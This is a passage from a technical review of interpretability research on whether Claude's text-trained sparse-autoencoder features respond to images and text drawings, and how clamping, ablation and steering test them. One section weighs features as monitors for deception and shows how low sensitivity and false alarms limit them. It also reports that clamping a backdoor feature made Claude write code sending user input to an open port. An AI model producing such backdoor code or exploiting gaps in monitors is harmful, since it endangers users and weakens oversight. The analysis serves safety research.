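That figure is too generous, because some features are active far more often than others and the filter removed an unknown number. But even if only 300 features remained and the team would have accepted any of ten as a good match, the chance of an accidental match in first place would be only 1 in 30. The next three features also fit the picture, which makes an accident even less likely, even if they aren't fully independent evidence. The evidence would be weaker only if the team tried many photographs and reported the best one, and the paper doesn't give the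 number tried.

To estimate how often features respond to both text and images, researchers would have to choose features without regard to how they respond to images. One feature's high rank on one photograph can't provide that rate.

### A survey that would measure the rate

The missing survey would start with a random sample of live features, say 400 from the largest dictionary. For each feature, people who have seen only its text examples would describe what a matching picture should show. Other people, who can't see how strongly the feature responds, would then find 20 pictures that match the description and a larger set that don't. The matching pictures should not contain the concept's name in writing. Some of the others should be near misses, such as a different red suspension bridge for a Golden Gate Bridge feature.

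Many features have no obvious matching picture. Templeton and colleagues describe features for positions in a list, elements of code syntax, functions that add numbers, and inner conflict. A screenshot of code might activate a syntax feature, but that would test whether Claude can read text in an image. People may disagree about which photographs show inner conflict. The survey should therefore sort features into visible things, abstract ideas, and syntax or individual words before anyone sees the image results, and report a separate rate for each group. Otherwise, a dictionary with many syntax features would appear to do badly for reasons unrelated to how well it represents images.

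Researchers also have to decide in advance how strongly a feature must respond to count as active. Counting any response above zero is too lenient, partly because the modality offset can activate a feature on almost every picture. Images also give a feature many chances to activate by accident. If an image fills 500 positions and the chance at each is 1 in 10,000, the feature will be active somewhere in about 5% of pictures. One solution is to run each feature on a separate set of unrelated pictures and set its threshold at the strength it exceeds on only 1% of them.

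With that threshold, it is possible to calculate how many features would pass by luck:

| Matching pictures required, out of 20 | Chance that an unrelated feature passes | Expected lucky passes among 400 features |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 18.2% | 73 |
| At least 2 | 1.7% | 7 |
| At least 3 | 0.1% | 0.4 |

Requiring only one match could thus produce a prevalence of 18% from a dictionary with no cross-modal features. Requiring three nearly eliminates these false positives. A feature that passes with three matches may still be unreliable, so the survey should also report how many of the 20 pictures activated each feature.

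The sample does not have to be large. For a measured share *p* among *n* features, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is widest when *p* is one half, where it is 4.9 percentage points for a sample of 400 features. The size of the dictionary hardly affects the margin, so 400 features are enough even for a dictionary of 12 million. The margins for the separate groups would be wider, at 9.8 points for a group of 100. If none of the 400 features passed, the true prevalence could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 90,000 features, so "many" could still be accurate.

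A random sample gives every feature the same chance of selection, so rarely active features count as much as frequently active ones. Weighting the sample by how often each feature is active would better show what usually happens when Claude sees a picture. Researchers should also count the features they exclude. If they dropped four-fifths of the sample because suitable pictures were hard to find, the rate among the remaining features would be a poor estimate of the rate for the whole dictionary.

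Relevance has to be tested separately, starting from random pictures. A rater would see each picture with the text descriptions of the features most active on either that picture or another one, and would judge whether the descriptions fit without knowing which picture they came from. This comparison is necessary because a description such as "outdoor places" fits many photographs.

A similar experiment that Anthropic has already run on text would be an easier starting point. Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had a feature by giving Claude 3 Sonnet short phrases, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five most active features on the last token of each. Claude explained each feature, and a person judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept. The team studied between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities,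 animals, and fruits and vegetables. Replacing the names of the animals and foods with photographs would show how often the same feature reaches the top five. The rate would probably be higher than for randomly chosen features, because these are concrete things with one-word names, and many of them are common.

### From images to safety monitoring

Anthropic hopes to use features to check whether a model is safe. In its summary of the research, Anthropic suggests monitoring AI systems for dangerous behaviours such as deceiving the user, and using interpretability as a "test set for safety" that finds problems left over after ordinary training. The response to images supports this hope through the following argument, with the steps that the paper leaves implicit filled in:

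1. A model that appears safe during training may behave differently on the inputs it gets in deployment.
2. Features can warn of this only if they keep their meaning on inputs unlike those that the dictionary learned from.
3. Image activations are very unlike the text activations that the dictionary learned from.
4. Text-trained features are nevertheless active on matching images.
5. Text-trained features might therefore also detect dangers in other unfamiliar inputs.

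The evidence for the fourth step shows that some features are active on some matching images. This refutes the idea that text-trained features are useless outside text. Using a feature as a monitor requires much stronger evidence, because a monitor has to respond to most instances of one particular danger. A feature with an image sensitivity of 30% would be inactive on 700 out of 1,000 images of that danger. Nobody has published the image sensitivity of any safety-relevant feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

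Combining features would help only if they miss different cases. Five features with a sensitivity of 30% would together miss about 17% of cases if their misses were independent. But Anthropic's snippets fell into types that activated different groups of features, so a monitor might respond to every case of one type and none of another. Researchers could use known examples to choose the most sensitive features, as they did when they found 1M/11480. This would work for dangers similar to those examples, but the argument is about unfamiliar dangers.

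False alarms are also a problem when the danger is rare. Suppose 10 out of a million images are dangerous, and a feature is active on nine of those 10 and on 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The feature could still be useful for choosing which images to examine more closely, but not for blocking them automatically.

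The weakest step in the argument is from images to other unfamiliar inputs. Claude 3 Sonnet was trained on images, although the dictionary was not, and that training may have favoured representing pictures and text in similar ways. Training may not have done the same for an unusual kind of deception that neither the model nor its developers have encountered. Success on images is therefore good evidence that a dictionary can work on kinds of activations it was not trained on, provided the model has learned to relate those inputs to text. A better test would use inputs that are new to both the dictionary and the model.

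Templeton and colleagues say that their work does not show that any feature is useful for safety, only that many seem plausibly useful. They point out that a model can represent lying without being about to lie, so an active feature does not by itself show what the model will do. They also warn that a feature's effects on the model may differ from what its activations suggest, although they had seen no evidence of this.

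## ASCII art and SVG drawings in Claude

Claude can also handle pictures made of text. ASCII art is a drawing made of typed characters. SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is code that lists shapes, with positions, sizes and colors, for a web browser to draw. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) looked for features that are active both on part of such a drawing and on prose about the same thing. Anthropic's interpretability team published the study as an informal update and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

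The researchers used Claude 3.5 Haiku for simple faces. For more complex drawings, and for experiments that changed what the model drew, they used the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the version before Anthropic fine-tunes it for conversation. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on a middle layer, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet work. The update doesn't give the size of the autoencoders or describe their training data.

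### Eyes in a drawing with no labels

Tarng and colleagues had Claude generate smiley faces in both formats and deleted every comment or description that might identify the face or its parts. They then checked which features were active when Claude 3.5 Haiku read what was left. A simple ASCII face might look like this:

```
   ______
  /      \
 |  @  @  |
 |  \__/  |
  \______/
```

The SVG face that they later used for steering has four elements on a 100-by-100-unit canvas. SVG measures vertical position from the top, so a position of 80 is below one of 60.

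| Element | Position and size | Part of the face |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow circle | Center (50, 50), radius 45 | Head |
| Black circle | Center (35, 40), radius 5 | Eye |
| Black circle | Center (65, 40), radius 5 | Eye |
| Black curve | From (30, 60) to (70, 60), bending towards (50, 80) | Smile |

One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active on the eyes in both ASCII art and SVG drawings, and on prose describing eyes in several languages. The feature can't depend on one particular token, because an "@", a line of code for a black circle and the words for "eye" in different languages are very different strings of characters.

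In Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers found features for many parts of a dog drawn in SVG. The features for eyes, mouth and nose were also active on an ASCII face. Several features were often active on the same line of SVG code, but each was most active on the code for its own body part. A hand-drawn dog gave similar results, with features for eyes, mouth, legs and head.

The researchers also tried a pelican riding a bicycle, which the programmer Simon Willison popularized as a test of language models. Features for the bike, wheels, feet, tail, eyes and mouth were active on the code for those parts, and a feature for soft or fluffy texture was active on the wings. Features for producing the word "bird" were only very weakly active. Because this test is well known, Claude may have seen similar drawings in training, so the hand-drawn dog is a somewhat better test of how the features respond to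 unfamiliar drawings.

### How the surrounding code changes a feature's response

A black circle could be an eye, a wheel or a button. Tarng and colleagues varied what came before a shape to find out how much context the features needed.

| Model | Change to the drawing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | An "@" with no ASCII art before it | Eye feature inactive |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two "@" signs after the top two lines of a head | Eye feature active |
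| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Small SVG circles after one large circle | Eye feature active |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Eyes moved before the rest of the face | Eye feature inactive |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One of the dog's eyes moved before its torso | Response to that eye fell; the other eye and both pupils still activated the feature |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mouth and tail curves moved away from the eyes | Mouth feature most active on the red collar |
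| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nose of the hand-drawn dog moved from before the eyes to after them | A nose feature became active |

The order matters because attention in a language model carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. When Claude reads a small black circle at the start of a file, it can't use information about a head that comes later. The top of the ASCII head could be as little as one underscore and a pair of slashes.

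Moving an element can also change the picture, because a browser draws SVG elements in order. A yellow head that comes after the eyes will cover them. The hand-drawn dog, however, looks the same wherever its nose comes in the code, provided the nose doesn't overlap the eyes. The nose feature was still active in only one version. The features therefore depend on what Claude has read so far, which may differ from what a person sees in the finished drawing.

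The features also activate on the wrong parts of a drawing. The dog's ears and nose somewhat activated the eye feature, and the collar activated the mouth feature along its whole length and into the bell. Tarng and colleagues compare this to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in clouds. They don't know whether the collar activated the feature because a rounded red rectangle looks like a mouth or because it was close to the eyes. The mouth feature did distinguish a mouth from a tail. It was slightly active at the start of the tail's code, but stopped as soon as the code gave the shape of the curve.

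The update reports that the eye feature is sensitive to the color of SVG circles and to the width and height of the whole drawing. However, it also describes the features in both models as quite resilient to changes in color or radius. Both could be true if these changes affect how strongly a feature activates without making it inactive, but the update gives no measurements.

Tarng and colleagues say that a circle must lie within a larger face-like structure to activate the eye feature, but the tests they describe move lines of code, and none changes only a shape's coordinates. One could keep the code in the same order and place the two small circles outside the head. If the eye feature were still active, it would be responding to small circles that follow a large one in the code, wherever they appear in the drawing.

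In ASCII art, the model has to work out positions by counting characters, and the eye feature is sensitive to the number of characters in each line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to decide when to start a new line. They found ten features in the first two layers that track the number of characters since the last line break. Each covers a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges are narrower for smaller counts. When they replaced the part of the activation that represents the count with the part for a different count, the model broke the line in a different place.

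A small ASCII face takes up the first few characters of each line, where these counts are most precise, so Claude might use them to line up an eye with the outline above it. Tarng and colleagues did not investigate how such low-level information activates the eye feature, so this link is only plausible.

### Steering a smiley face

Tarng and colleagues tested whether a feature that is active on a smile also helps the model draw one. They gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for the SVG face, without labels, and asked for a simple drawing in a similar style. They then steered the model by changing the strength of a chosen feature while the model wrote its answer.

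The researchers mostly used what they call motor neurons, features that make words for a concept more likely to come next. A "say smile" feature, for example, is active on the tokens that "smile" most often follows, and it was also active on the ASCII face just before the mouth. They found these features by looking for activity on plain sentences about smiles, eyes, cats and similar subjects. Because they selected the features from prose, testing them on drawings is fairer than it would be if they had selected them from drawings.

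Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Visual Features Across Modalities*, describes a figure of six steered faces. The table combines his descriptions with those in the update.

| Feature | Change in strength | Resulting picture |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | A close copy of the original, with a lower smile |
| "Say smile" | Negative, about halfway to the frown | A straight mouth |
| "Say smile" | More strongly negative | A frown |
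| "Say cat" | Positive | A gray face with triangular ears, whiskers and a muzzle |
| "Say wrinkles" | Positive | A beige face with wrinkles and eyelashes |
| Unicorn | Positive | A pink face with a yellow horn and diamond earrings |
| Owl | Positive | A brown face with large round eyes and a small beak |
| Lion | Positive | An orange circle with a yellow face inside it |
| Eye | Presumably positive | A white circle with a large black pupil and a highlight |

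Steering negatively on the same smile feature also turned the ASCII smiley's smile into a frown. The only numerical steering strength the update gives is zero, which here means leaving the model unsteered. Clamping a feature to zero would instead switch the feature off.

The code helps to explain how a smile can turn smoothly into a frown. If the third point of the mouth curve is at height *c*, the middle of the mouth is at:

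$$y_{\text{middle}} = \frac{60 + 2c + 60}{4} = 30 + \frac{c}{2}$$

In the original face, *c* is 80, which puts the middle of the mouth at 70, below the corners at 60, and makes a smile. With *c* at 60 the mouth is straight, and with *c* at 40 the middle rises to 50, which makes a frown. Claude could therefore produce all three expressions by changing one number. A cat or an owl requires several new shapes in suitable places, so those pictures are better evidence that a feature can control a whole drawing.

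The original face already had two eyes, but steering with the eye feature turned the entire circle into one large eye. The feature seems to have changed the subject of the drawing while keeping its round, simple style.

Arbitrary changes to the activations would be unlikely to produce a horn for "unicorn" and a beak for "owl". However, Tarng and colleagues report that steering worked for a subset of the features, without saying how many they tried or how many attempts each picture took, so the pictures do not show how often steering succeeds. Perceptual features, which are active on tokens about a concept, were less effective for steering than motor neurons. The feature that responds best to an eye in a drawing may therefore not be the best one for steering the model to draw an eye.

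Alternatively, the steered model may have written the word "cat" in a comment or label and then drawn what it had named. The feature would still have caused the drawing, but only by making the word more likely. The update's text doesn't say whether the generated code contained any such words.

### Why a text drawing is not a photograph

Tarng and colleagues count SVG, ASCII art and prose as different modalities, so they call their features cross-modal. The model receives all three as sequences of text tokens, with no image positions and no modality offset.

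*ASCIIBench* (2025), a test of how well language models understand and produce ASCII art, points out that ASCII art already occurs in the training data of text-only models, and SVG code is common on the web. A dictionary trained on a broad sample of text could have learned from both, whereas the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were trained without any image activations. The photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge was therefore a harder test of whether a dictionary works on unfamiliar activations. But the drawings were a better-controlled test of whether a feature represents more than a word, because the researchers could remove every label and rearrange the parts one at a time.

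Removing the labels doesn't rule out every explanation based on words. Programmers often add comments such as "left eye" to SVG code, so Claude may have learned that two small circles after a large one tend to occur near the word "eye". The feature could then be active because the model has inferred the missing label, just as internal naming could explain responses to photographs. The study's results don't distinguish this from a more visual understanding of the face. Testing unusual drawings, such as a face turned on its side or one with eyes made of many short lines, could make the two easier to distinguish.

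An active feature also doesn't indicate how reliably a model recognises drawings. *ASCIIEval*, a benchmark that tested tens of models on ASCII art, found that proprietary models exceeded 70% accuracy on certain categories when they received the drawing as text. Accuracy depended on the length of the drawing. None of the models benefited from receiving the drawing as both text and an image, so models may not combine the two forms effectively.

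The steering results in Claude are similarly limited to text, because Tarng and colleagues found their features in text and used them to change text. The results therefore don't contradict Rajaram and colleagues' finding in LLaVA-Next that, when applied at image positions, directions taken from text had no more effect than random ones.

SVG offers a direct way to connect the two kinds of evidence. Researchers could convert the smiley face into an ordinary image, give it to Claude, and check whether the same eye feature is active at the image positions. The image and the code would describe the same face, without a caption or background scenery to complicate the comparison. Researchers could then remove the two black circles to test whether the feature responds to the eyes or to any yellow face.

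## What clamping a feature does when the prompt contains an image

A feature can be active on a picture without affecting what the model writes about it. Templeton and colleagues raise this problem for features in general, and they test whether a feature matters by clamping it and looking for a change in the output. Their paper describes many clamping experiments on text prompts but none on a prompt that contains an image.

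### How the procedure works

The researchers clamp a feature while the model is running:

1. They take the activation **x** from the middle layer and run the sparse autoencoder on it, which gives the feature strengths and the rebuilt activation **x̂**.
2. They subtract one from the other to get the reconstruction error, **e** = **x** − **x̂**.
3. They replace the strength of one feature with a chosen value and leave the others unchanged.
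4. They rebuild the activation from the new set of strengths and add **e** back.
5. They pass the result to the later layers.

They repeat this at every token position and for every input, so the feature has the same strength throughout the prompt and the answer.

Most of this arithmetic cancels out. Let **u**<sub>i</sub> be the direction of feature *i*, scaled to length one, and let *a*<sub>i</sub>(**x**) be the feature's current strength along it. The chosen value is *k*. The original reconstruction contains the term *a*<sub>i</sub>(**x**)**u**<sub>i</sub>, and the new one has *k***u**<sub>i</sub> in its place:

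$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} - a_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_i + k\,\mathbf{u}_i + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} + \big(k - a_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

Clamping adds a multiple of one direction to the activation and changes nothing else, so it does no extra damage when the dictionary reconstructs an image poorly. Discarding the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct would remove up to 35% of the variance of a text activation before any steering, and possibly more of an image activation.

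Templeton and colleagues measure *k* in multiples of the feature's maximum strength on the dictionary's training text. The encoder never produces a negative strength, but *k* can be negative, which pushes the activation in the opposite direction. They typically tried values between −10 and 10. Interesting results usually required a strength outside the range that occurs naturally. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features together, and they changed only one. At extreme values such as 100 or −100, the model usually produces nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

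### Clamping on text prompts

Templeton and colleagues describe what happened when they clamped four of the features that respond to images.

| Feature | Clamped to | Effect on Claude 3 Sonnet's answer to a text prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Claude identifies itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Claude mentions a bridge when it otherwise would not |
| Unsafe code | 5 | Claude writes a C program that reserves one byte too few for a string and never frees the memory |
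| Backdoors | Not given | Claude writes code that opens a port and sends user input to it, with variable names such as "socket_backdoor" |

The researchers named the bridge and transit features based on passages where they are active, then clamped them in contexts where they are inactive. The effects still matched the names, which is good evidence that the later layers use these directions much as the names suggest, at least at text positions.

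In the same week as the paper, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. It brought up the bridge in reply to most questions. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When users asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually described the bridge. Anthropic stresses that it only changed activations inside the model, and did not give Claude a hidden instruction to play a bridge or train the model on new examples.

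All three examples are written questions, and the announcement reports no conversation about an uploaded image. Such a conversation would be hard to interpret anyway. If a user uploaded a photograph of a cat and Claude mentioned the bridge, it might have done the same with most prompts.

### Why a high clamp says little about the picture

Suppose a photograph of the bridge activates the bridge feature at 0.8 of its maximum where a tower appears, and less or not at all elsewhere. The table shows how much each clamp adds along the feature's direction, in multiples of that maximum.

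| Position | Strength before | Added by clamping to 10 | Added by clamping to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a tower | 0.8 | +9.2 | −0.8 |
| Patch with part of a cable | 0.3 | +9.7 | −0.3 |
| Patch of sky | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Word in the user's question | 0 | +10 | 0 |

Clamping the feature to 10 increases its activation almost as much on the tower as on the sky. It also adds the full amount on the words of the question, which aren't part of the picture. A reply about the bridge would show that the feature affects Claude's writing, which the text experiments had already shown.

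The clamp also erases the feature's own response to the picture, so the bridge feature has a strength of 10 at every position whether the photograph shows the bridge or a cat. If Claude still described the two photographs differently, the difference would have to come from other features, from the reconstruction error, or from information that had already reached the text positions. A high clamp can therefore help measure what information about a picture Claude has without the clamped feature.

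A more informative experiment would clamp the feature only at image positions, at a strength that real pictures produce. Researchers could take a photograph of a plain concrete bridge, set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 0.8 on the patches that show the bridge, and ask Claude which bridge it is. If Claude answered "the Golden Gate Bridge", the later layers would be using the feature at image positions to identify what the picture shows. As a control, researchers could add a vector of the same length in the direction of an unrelated feature.

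Failure at 0.8 would be harder to interpret, because text features also tend to need unnaturally high strengths when researchers change them one at a time. Researchers could clarify such a result by gradually raising the strength and comparing the value needed at image positions with the value needed for a written description of the same concrete bridge. A much higher value for the picture would suggest that the later layers use this direction less at image positions, or have less opportunity to use it.

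The same design could test the backdoor feature. If clamping it made Claude report a hidden device in a photograph of an ordinary necklace, that would show that the feature represents more than software backdoors and affects what Claude reports seeing.

### What an ablation would measure

Clamping the feature to zero removes exactly what the dictionary attributes to it, which in the example is 0.8 at the tower, 0.3 at the cable and nothing at the other positions. If Claude then became less likely to name the bridge, the feature's response to the picture must have contributed to the answer.

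Templeton and colleagues used ablation on text to find the features that contributed to particular answers. For one prompt, Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They measured how much removing each feature reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are roughly the intermediate steps a person would expect.

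Those features were not the most active ones. The California feature ranked 97th by strength, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. Across this prompt and another about a man who wants to be alone, the correlation between a feature's strength and its ablation effect was 0.12. Templeton and colleagues call the basketball example somewhat cherry-picked, but it still suggests that a feature can be strongly active on a photograph without having a large effect. The bridge feature being the most active one on the photograph of the bridge is therefore weak evidence that Claude relies on it to recognise the bridge.

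Ablating every feature separately would be slow for a picture. With 500 image positions and 300 active features at each, it would take 150,000 runs of the model. A cheaper method, called attribution, estimates all the effects from a single gradient **g**, which gives the rate at which the preference for one answer over another changes with each number in the activation:

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{g})$$

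On the two text prompts, attribution correlated with the measured effects at about 0.81. Researchers could compute attributions for a photograph of the bridge and the words "Golden" and "Brooklyn", then ablate only the features with the largest estimated effects.

Zero may be the wrong baseline for an image. If the modality offset activates the bridge feature at 0.2 on every picture, only 0.6 of its 0.8 activation comes from the bridge. Templeton and colleagues mention attribution patching, an established technique that takes the baseline from a second prompt. If that prompt were a photograph without the bridge, the feature would be clamped to 0.2 instead of zero, which would leave the offset in place.

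### Why Claude might still recognise the bridge

The bridge feature could have contributed to Claude's original answer even if Claude still named the bridge correctly after the ablation, because the rest of the activation contains much of the same information.

Several related features can identify an object together, such as the three that ranked just behind the bridge feature, which were for San Francisco and landmarks. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. Likewise, few objects fit both "San Francisco" and "suspension bridge."

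Related features can also still contribute along the bridge direction after the bridge feature is removed. For example, if a San Francisco feature has a strength of 0.6 and its direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the bridge direction, it still contributes 0.3 along the bridge direction.

The reconstruction error is another possible source. The procedure adds it back unchanged, and it may contain visual details that a text-trained dictionary has no feature for. It may also contain part of the bridge feature. If shrinkage from the L1 penalty had reduced the feature's true strength at the tower from 1.0 to 0.8, the missing 0.2 would be in the error, where ablation can't remove it.

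Finally, the clamp may come too late in the model, after earlier layers have already copied the bridge's identity to the words of the question. LLaVA-Next, for example, wrote coherent descriptions without any image activations after layer 12. Ablating one feature at the image positions halfway through Claude might have just as little effect, even if the feature mattered in earlier layers.

The size of the change in Claude's scores is more informative than whether its answer changes. For example, Claude's score for "Golden" might be 6 higher than its score for "Brooklyn", with the bridge feature contributing 2 of this, related features 3 and the error 1. A lead of 6 corresponds to odds of about 403 to 1. Ablating the bridge feature would remove a third of the lead, reducing the odds to about 55 to 1, but Claude would still answer "Golden" nearly every time.

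Ablating groups of features would show which of these explanations is right. If the answer stayed the same after ablating the bridge feature alone but changed after ablating all four top-ranked features, the related features had been compensating. If it stayed the same in both cases, the next step would be to examine the reconstruction error and the text positions. Nobody has published either result for Claude with an image prompt, so the nearest evidence comes from other models.

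### Clamping features inside the image encoder

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) clamped features in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses CLIP as its image encoder. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's layer 22 patch activations for ImageNet pictures. They then set one feature to a chosen value at every patch and left the language model unchanged.

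In one test, researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a feature for pencils, the poem moved from love and the color white to the attributes of pencils, and finally to pencils alone. In another test, they clamped features to negative values while LLaVA described photographs. Given a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, but still described the board and the strawberries. Given a photograph of a laptop and a pencil holder, it first called the laptop a computer monitor and then left it out.

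The researchers also asked LLaVA to say in one word what an image showed, then used CLIP to score how similar that word was to the 16 images that most activated the clamped feature.

| Image | Features tested | Score without steering | Score with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank white image | 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet pictures | 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

For comparison, ImageNet pictures scored 0.283 on average with the correct class name and 0.185 with a random one. Steering therefore covered about half the distance between those two scores. CLIP supplied both the features and the scores, so scores from a source unrelated to CLIP would be more convincing.

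This is the closest of the published experiments to clamping Claude on a photograph, because it sets a feature's strength and sometimes uses a real picture. But the dictionary learned from images, and the edit takes place before the picture reaches the language model. It shows that the language model responds to changes in its visual input, and leaves open whether a direction learned from text would work at an image position. Pach and colleagues also decode the edited strengths without adding the reconstruction error back:

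$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(k - a_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{u}_i - \mathbf{e}$$

The last term removes whatever the dictionary couldn't rebuild, so part of any change in the answer may not come from the clamped feature. Running the same pictures through the autoencoder without clamping anything would measure this effect. The effect is unlikely to explain the pencil poem, which became more about pencils as the feature's value rose. The knife result isn't quite an ablation, because a negative value pushes the activation below zero.

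*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* uses a similar intervention to find out what features mean. It adds one feature's direction at every position in the encoder as it processes a white image, then asks the language model to describe the image. Each dictionary has 8,192 features learned from ImageNet.

The paper tests each description by having an image generator draw it and comparing the feature's response to the drawing with its response to a random ImageNet picture. In the middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder, the drawing produced the stronger response 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Descriptions based on the pictures that most activate a feature did better, at 72.3% or 79.1% depending on how the method highlighted the active patches. Steering with random vectors of the same length and swapping in other features' directions both did substantially worse,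 so the descriptions depend on which feature the researchers add.

Steering worked better when the pictures that most activated a feature had something irrelevant in common. For one feature, those pictures suggested the description "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering on a white image produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with dark berries. A closer comparison covered the 300 features where the two methods' scores for locating the active patches differed most. When the example pictures had heat maps drawn over them, the example-based method described a background as an animal in 125 cases for Gemma 3 and 125 for InternVL3-14B, while steering never did.

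A blank image could help in the same way with Claude's bridge feature, since it contains no red paint, fog or water. If researchers raised the feature at the image positions of a white picture and Claude reported seeing the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature alone would be enough to produce that report. The published study doesn't test this, because it adds image-trained features inside the encoder. It also doesn't test whether a feature is necessary for recognising a real picture, since its aim is to describe features.

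### Steering image and text positions separately

Golden Gate Claude changed every position at once. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, steered image positions and text positions separately inside the language models of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Instead of a dictionary of directions, they divided the activations at each layer into 8,192 clusters. Some clusters contained mostly image activations and others mostly text. They then moved activations towards the center **μ** of a chosen cluster:

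$$\mathbf{x}' = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

They tried 15 values of α from 0.15 to 0.8, with 50 text clusters and 50 image clusters per layer. When they steered image positions, the model received a plain gray image and the prompt "Describe the image:". Another language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on each of two measures, fluency and how well it matched the cluster's label. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two averages, so fluent text on the wrong subject scored zero. They took each cluster's best score over all values of α and reported the median.

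| Positions steered in LLaVA, layer 8 | Type of cluster | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Image | 1.307 |
| Image | Text | 1.244 |
| Text | Image | 0.921 |

Moving image positions towards a text cluster worked almost as well as moving them towards an image cluster. This is surprising at layer 8, where none of the 8,192 clusters really mixed image and text activations. The result might seem to show that LLaVA uses the same directions for images and text.

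The equation suggests, more simply, that the edit may work by making the image position close to a text position, which later layers then treat like a word. At α = 0.8, only a fifth of the original image activation remains, with its modality offset reduced by the same proportion, and the rest is an average text activation. Clamping a feature changes much less, since it leaves the offset and everything else about the picture in place. A text-trained feature could therefore fail even though a whole text activation succeeds.

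Kachko and colleagues also tested methods that add a single direction, which are closer to clamping. One direction was the average difference between 72 sentences about a concept and 72 neutral sentences. It scored 0.094 for the concepts of the image clusters when added at image positions in layer 8 of LLaVA. Directions from a sparse autoencoder designed for both images and text scored 0.227, but on a different set of concepts. The 0.094 result agrees with the failure of text directions in *Line of Sight*.

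However, both methods did poorly across the whole experiment. When people rated 80 outputs on the same scale, the median was 1.64 for cluster steering, 0.31 for the autoencoder and 0.30 for the difference between sentences. Asking the model to focus on the concept scored 1.43. The weak results at image positions may therefore reflect weak directions as well as a difference between images and text.

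Some evidence also suggests that text-trained features make better steering directions than differences between examples. Templeton and colleagues compared the two in Claude 3 Sonnet on seven text cases where clamping a feature had worked. Difference vectors, each built from only one or two examples of the concept and a matching contrast, worked about as well as the features in two cases and failed in the other five. The team adjusted the strengths by hand and expects difference vectors to improve with more examples, so the comparison doesn't show that features are better in general. It does mean that the failures in LLaVA can't rule out a text-trained feature that works at image positions.

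The gray image also limits the experiment because it gives the model almost nothing to describe that could conflict with the edit. Overriding a clear photograph of a cat would be harder. Kachko and colleagues report that steering was less reliable in late layers, which is a reason to test a text-trained feature at several depths.

### Text directions that change generated pictures

Directions from text do carry over in some models that produce pictures. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which write text and draw images one token at a time with the same weights. They built vectors for eight concepts, including emotion, age, cleanliness and size. For each concept they used 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", or 100 pairs of edited images.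 The vector is the average difference within the pairs:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\big(\mathbf{x}^{+}_j - \mathbf{x}^{-}_j\big)$$

The two members of each pair are either both text or both images, so the modality offset cancels out. The researchers then added the vector to the tokens the model was generating, in a range of neighboring layers. A judge model compared each steered output with an unsteered one and picked the one that showed more of the concept. To measure transfer, the researchers divided the success of a vector from the other modality by the success of a vector from the same modality, a ratio they call recovery.

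In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors recovered 84% of the effect of image vectors on pictures, and image vectors recovered 74% of the effect of text vectors on writing. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors steered pictures better than image vectors did, with average recoveries of 110% and 120%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mostly to weak image vectors in those two models, which makes the high percentages less impressive.

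Transfer also depended on the concept. Emotion had an average recovery of 0.95 in both directions. Size had a recovery of 1.12 from text to images but only 0.32 from images to text, and transfer failed in most settings for left versus right. A vector for formal language made the people in generated pictures dress more formally, although the researchers built it without reference to clothing. Text and image vectors for the same concept tended to transfer better when their directions were more similar.

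Transferred vectors generally needed larger multipliers, and the researchers tested each setting over its own range of multipliers, which ended just after the outputs broke down. A recovery of 84% therefore doesn't mean that the text vector had 84% of the effect at the same strength. A direction only partly aligned with the image direction could score well if the model tolerates a large enough multiple of it.

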